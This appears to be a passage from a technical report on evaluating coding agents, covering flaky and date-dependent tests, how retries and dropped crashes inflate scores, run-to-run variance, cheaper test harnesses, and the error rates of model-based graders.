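Network faults can look like the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers answered more slowly at busy times, although they didn't measure this formally. In *RecreationWorld*, if the connection to the visual judge breaks, the harness repeats the judgement instead of failing the candidate.

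Some tests depend on the date. The script for the bicycle shop books a repair on 15 March 2027. After that day, a correct page will refuse the booking because the date has passed, so the test will fail it. Saving the container image doesn't help, because a container normally uses the host's clock. The test should either choose a date relative to today or run with a fixed clock.

### Flaky tests and the trouble with retries

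A flaky test can pass and fail on the same unchanged program. The usual way to find one is to run it several times on the reference program and discard it if it ever fails, as Yang and colleagues did. If a test fails at random with probability *f*, the chance of catching it in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| How often the test fails | Caught in 5 runs | Caught in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
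| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

Tests that rarely fail therefore tend to remain in the suite, and under strict scoring their failures add up. If 10 of a task's 770 tests each fail 1% of the time, a perfect program fails the task about 10% of the time. Such tests help explain why bencalvert04 expects even the original programs to average slightly below 100% on ProgramBench.

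Running tests on the reference program also reveals only the flakiness that this program can trigger. A fast reference written in C may always answer within a test's time limit, while a correct Python copy runs close to the limit and sometimes exceeds it.

Retrying failed tests favours faulty programs because it can hide intermittent faults. Suppose a timing fault makes a to-do list lose a new task 30% of the time, which users would notice every day. A single run catches the fault 30% of the time. If the harness allows two retries and accepts any pass, the program fails only when all three runs fail, which happens 2.7% of the time.

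Retrying whole attempts has a similar effect. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 75% on average if the harness retried every failure once. That may be a legitimate pass@2 score, but it shouldn't be reported as pass@1. Dropping crashed attempts can also inflate the result. If 50% of all attempts succeed and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises the success rate to 53.1%. Anthropic found that most of the crashed attempts in its tests would have failed anyway.

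It is fairer to retry only when the harness has recorded a specific fault of its own, such as a lost connection. If a test sometimes fails without a known cause, the harness can compare how often it fails on the candidate and on the reference.

Scores would vary even on perfect machines, because agents behave differently from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent typically differ by about 2 points, so one run of each agent is not enough to establish a 2-point improvement.

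### Cheaper ways to test

Web applications can be tested without a full virtual machine. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents operate eight simulated scientific instruments, such as electron microscopes, entirely in a browser. A script inside each page records what the agent has completed, so the grader doesn't need access to an operating system. For some instruments, the harness can also jump to a later step instead of repeating the earlier ones. The same approach would suit web programs built by agents, although jumping ahead wouldn't test whether a user could reach that step. Testing a Windows program would still require a Windows machine.

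A harness can also run fewer tests. Under the all-pass rate, it can stop at the first failure, because later results can't change the verdict. This saves the most time on bad programs, but the harness can't then compute the test pass rate. Running a random sample is riskier, because a program that fails one of 770 tests would pass a random 100 of them 87% of the time. A carefully chosen subset can do much better, as the reduced version of EvalPlus showed for short functions.

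These savings matter most when the tests are expensive, for instance because a testing agent runs them. They would hardly reduce the $1,459 in the ProgramBench example, where all the tests together cost $69.

### Graders that never run the program

A learned grader is a model that predicts whether a program is correct from its source code and perhaps the record of the agent's work. It doesn't need an image, a sandbox or a test machine, which makes it tempting for training, where there may be millions of programs to grade.

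Language models can be inaccurate when they judge programs by reading the code. In a study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 10% of working web features and accepted 44% of faulty or missing ones when it judged them from the code. Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model, also raised many false alarms when it reviewed code in a study by Hong and colleagues.

If a learned grader had GPT-4.1's error rates on whole programs, and 30 of 100 programs were correct, it would accept 27 correct programs and about 31 faulty ones. More than half of the programs it accepted would be faulty, which is too many for a benchmark score or a training reward.

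It could still work as a filter before the real tests. The harness would test the 58 accepted programs and skip the other 42, 3 of which are correct. Losing those 3 is acceptable when someone is collecting training examples and has plenty to choose from, but not when every program needs a fair grade.

The filter also has to cost less than the tests it replaces. In the ProgramBench example, testing one program costs about 35 cents, so skipping 42% of the tests saves about 15 cents per program. If having a model read the code costs more than that, the filter loses money. The saving is even less worthwhile when the agent has already spent $90 building the application. Learned graders are more useful when programs are short and cheap to generate but hard to run, such as small patches to thousands of projects that each need their own image.
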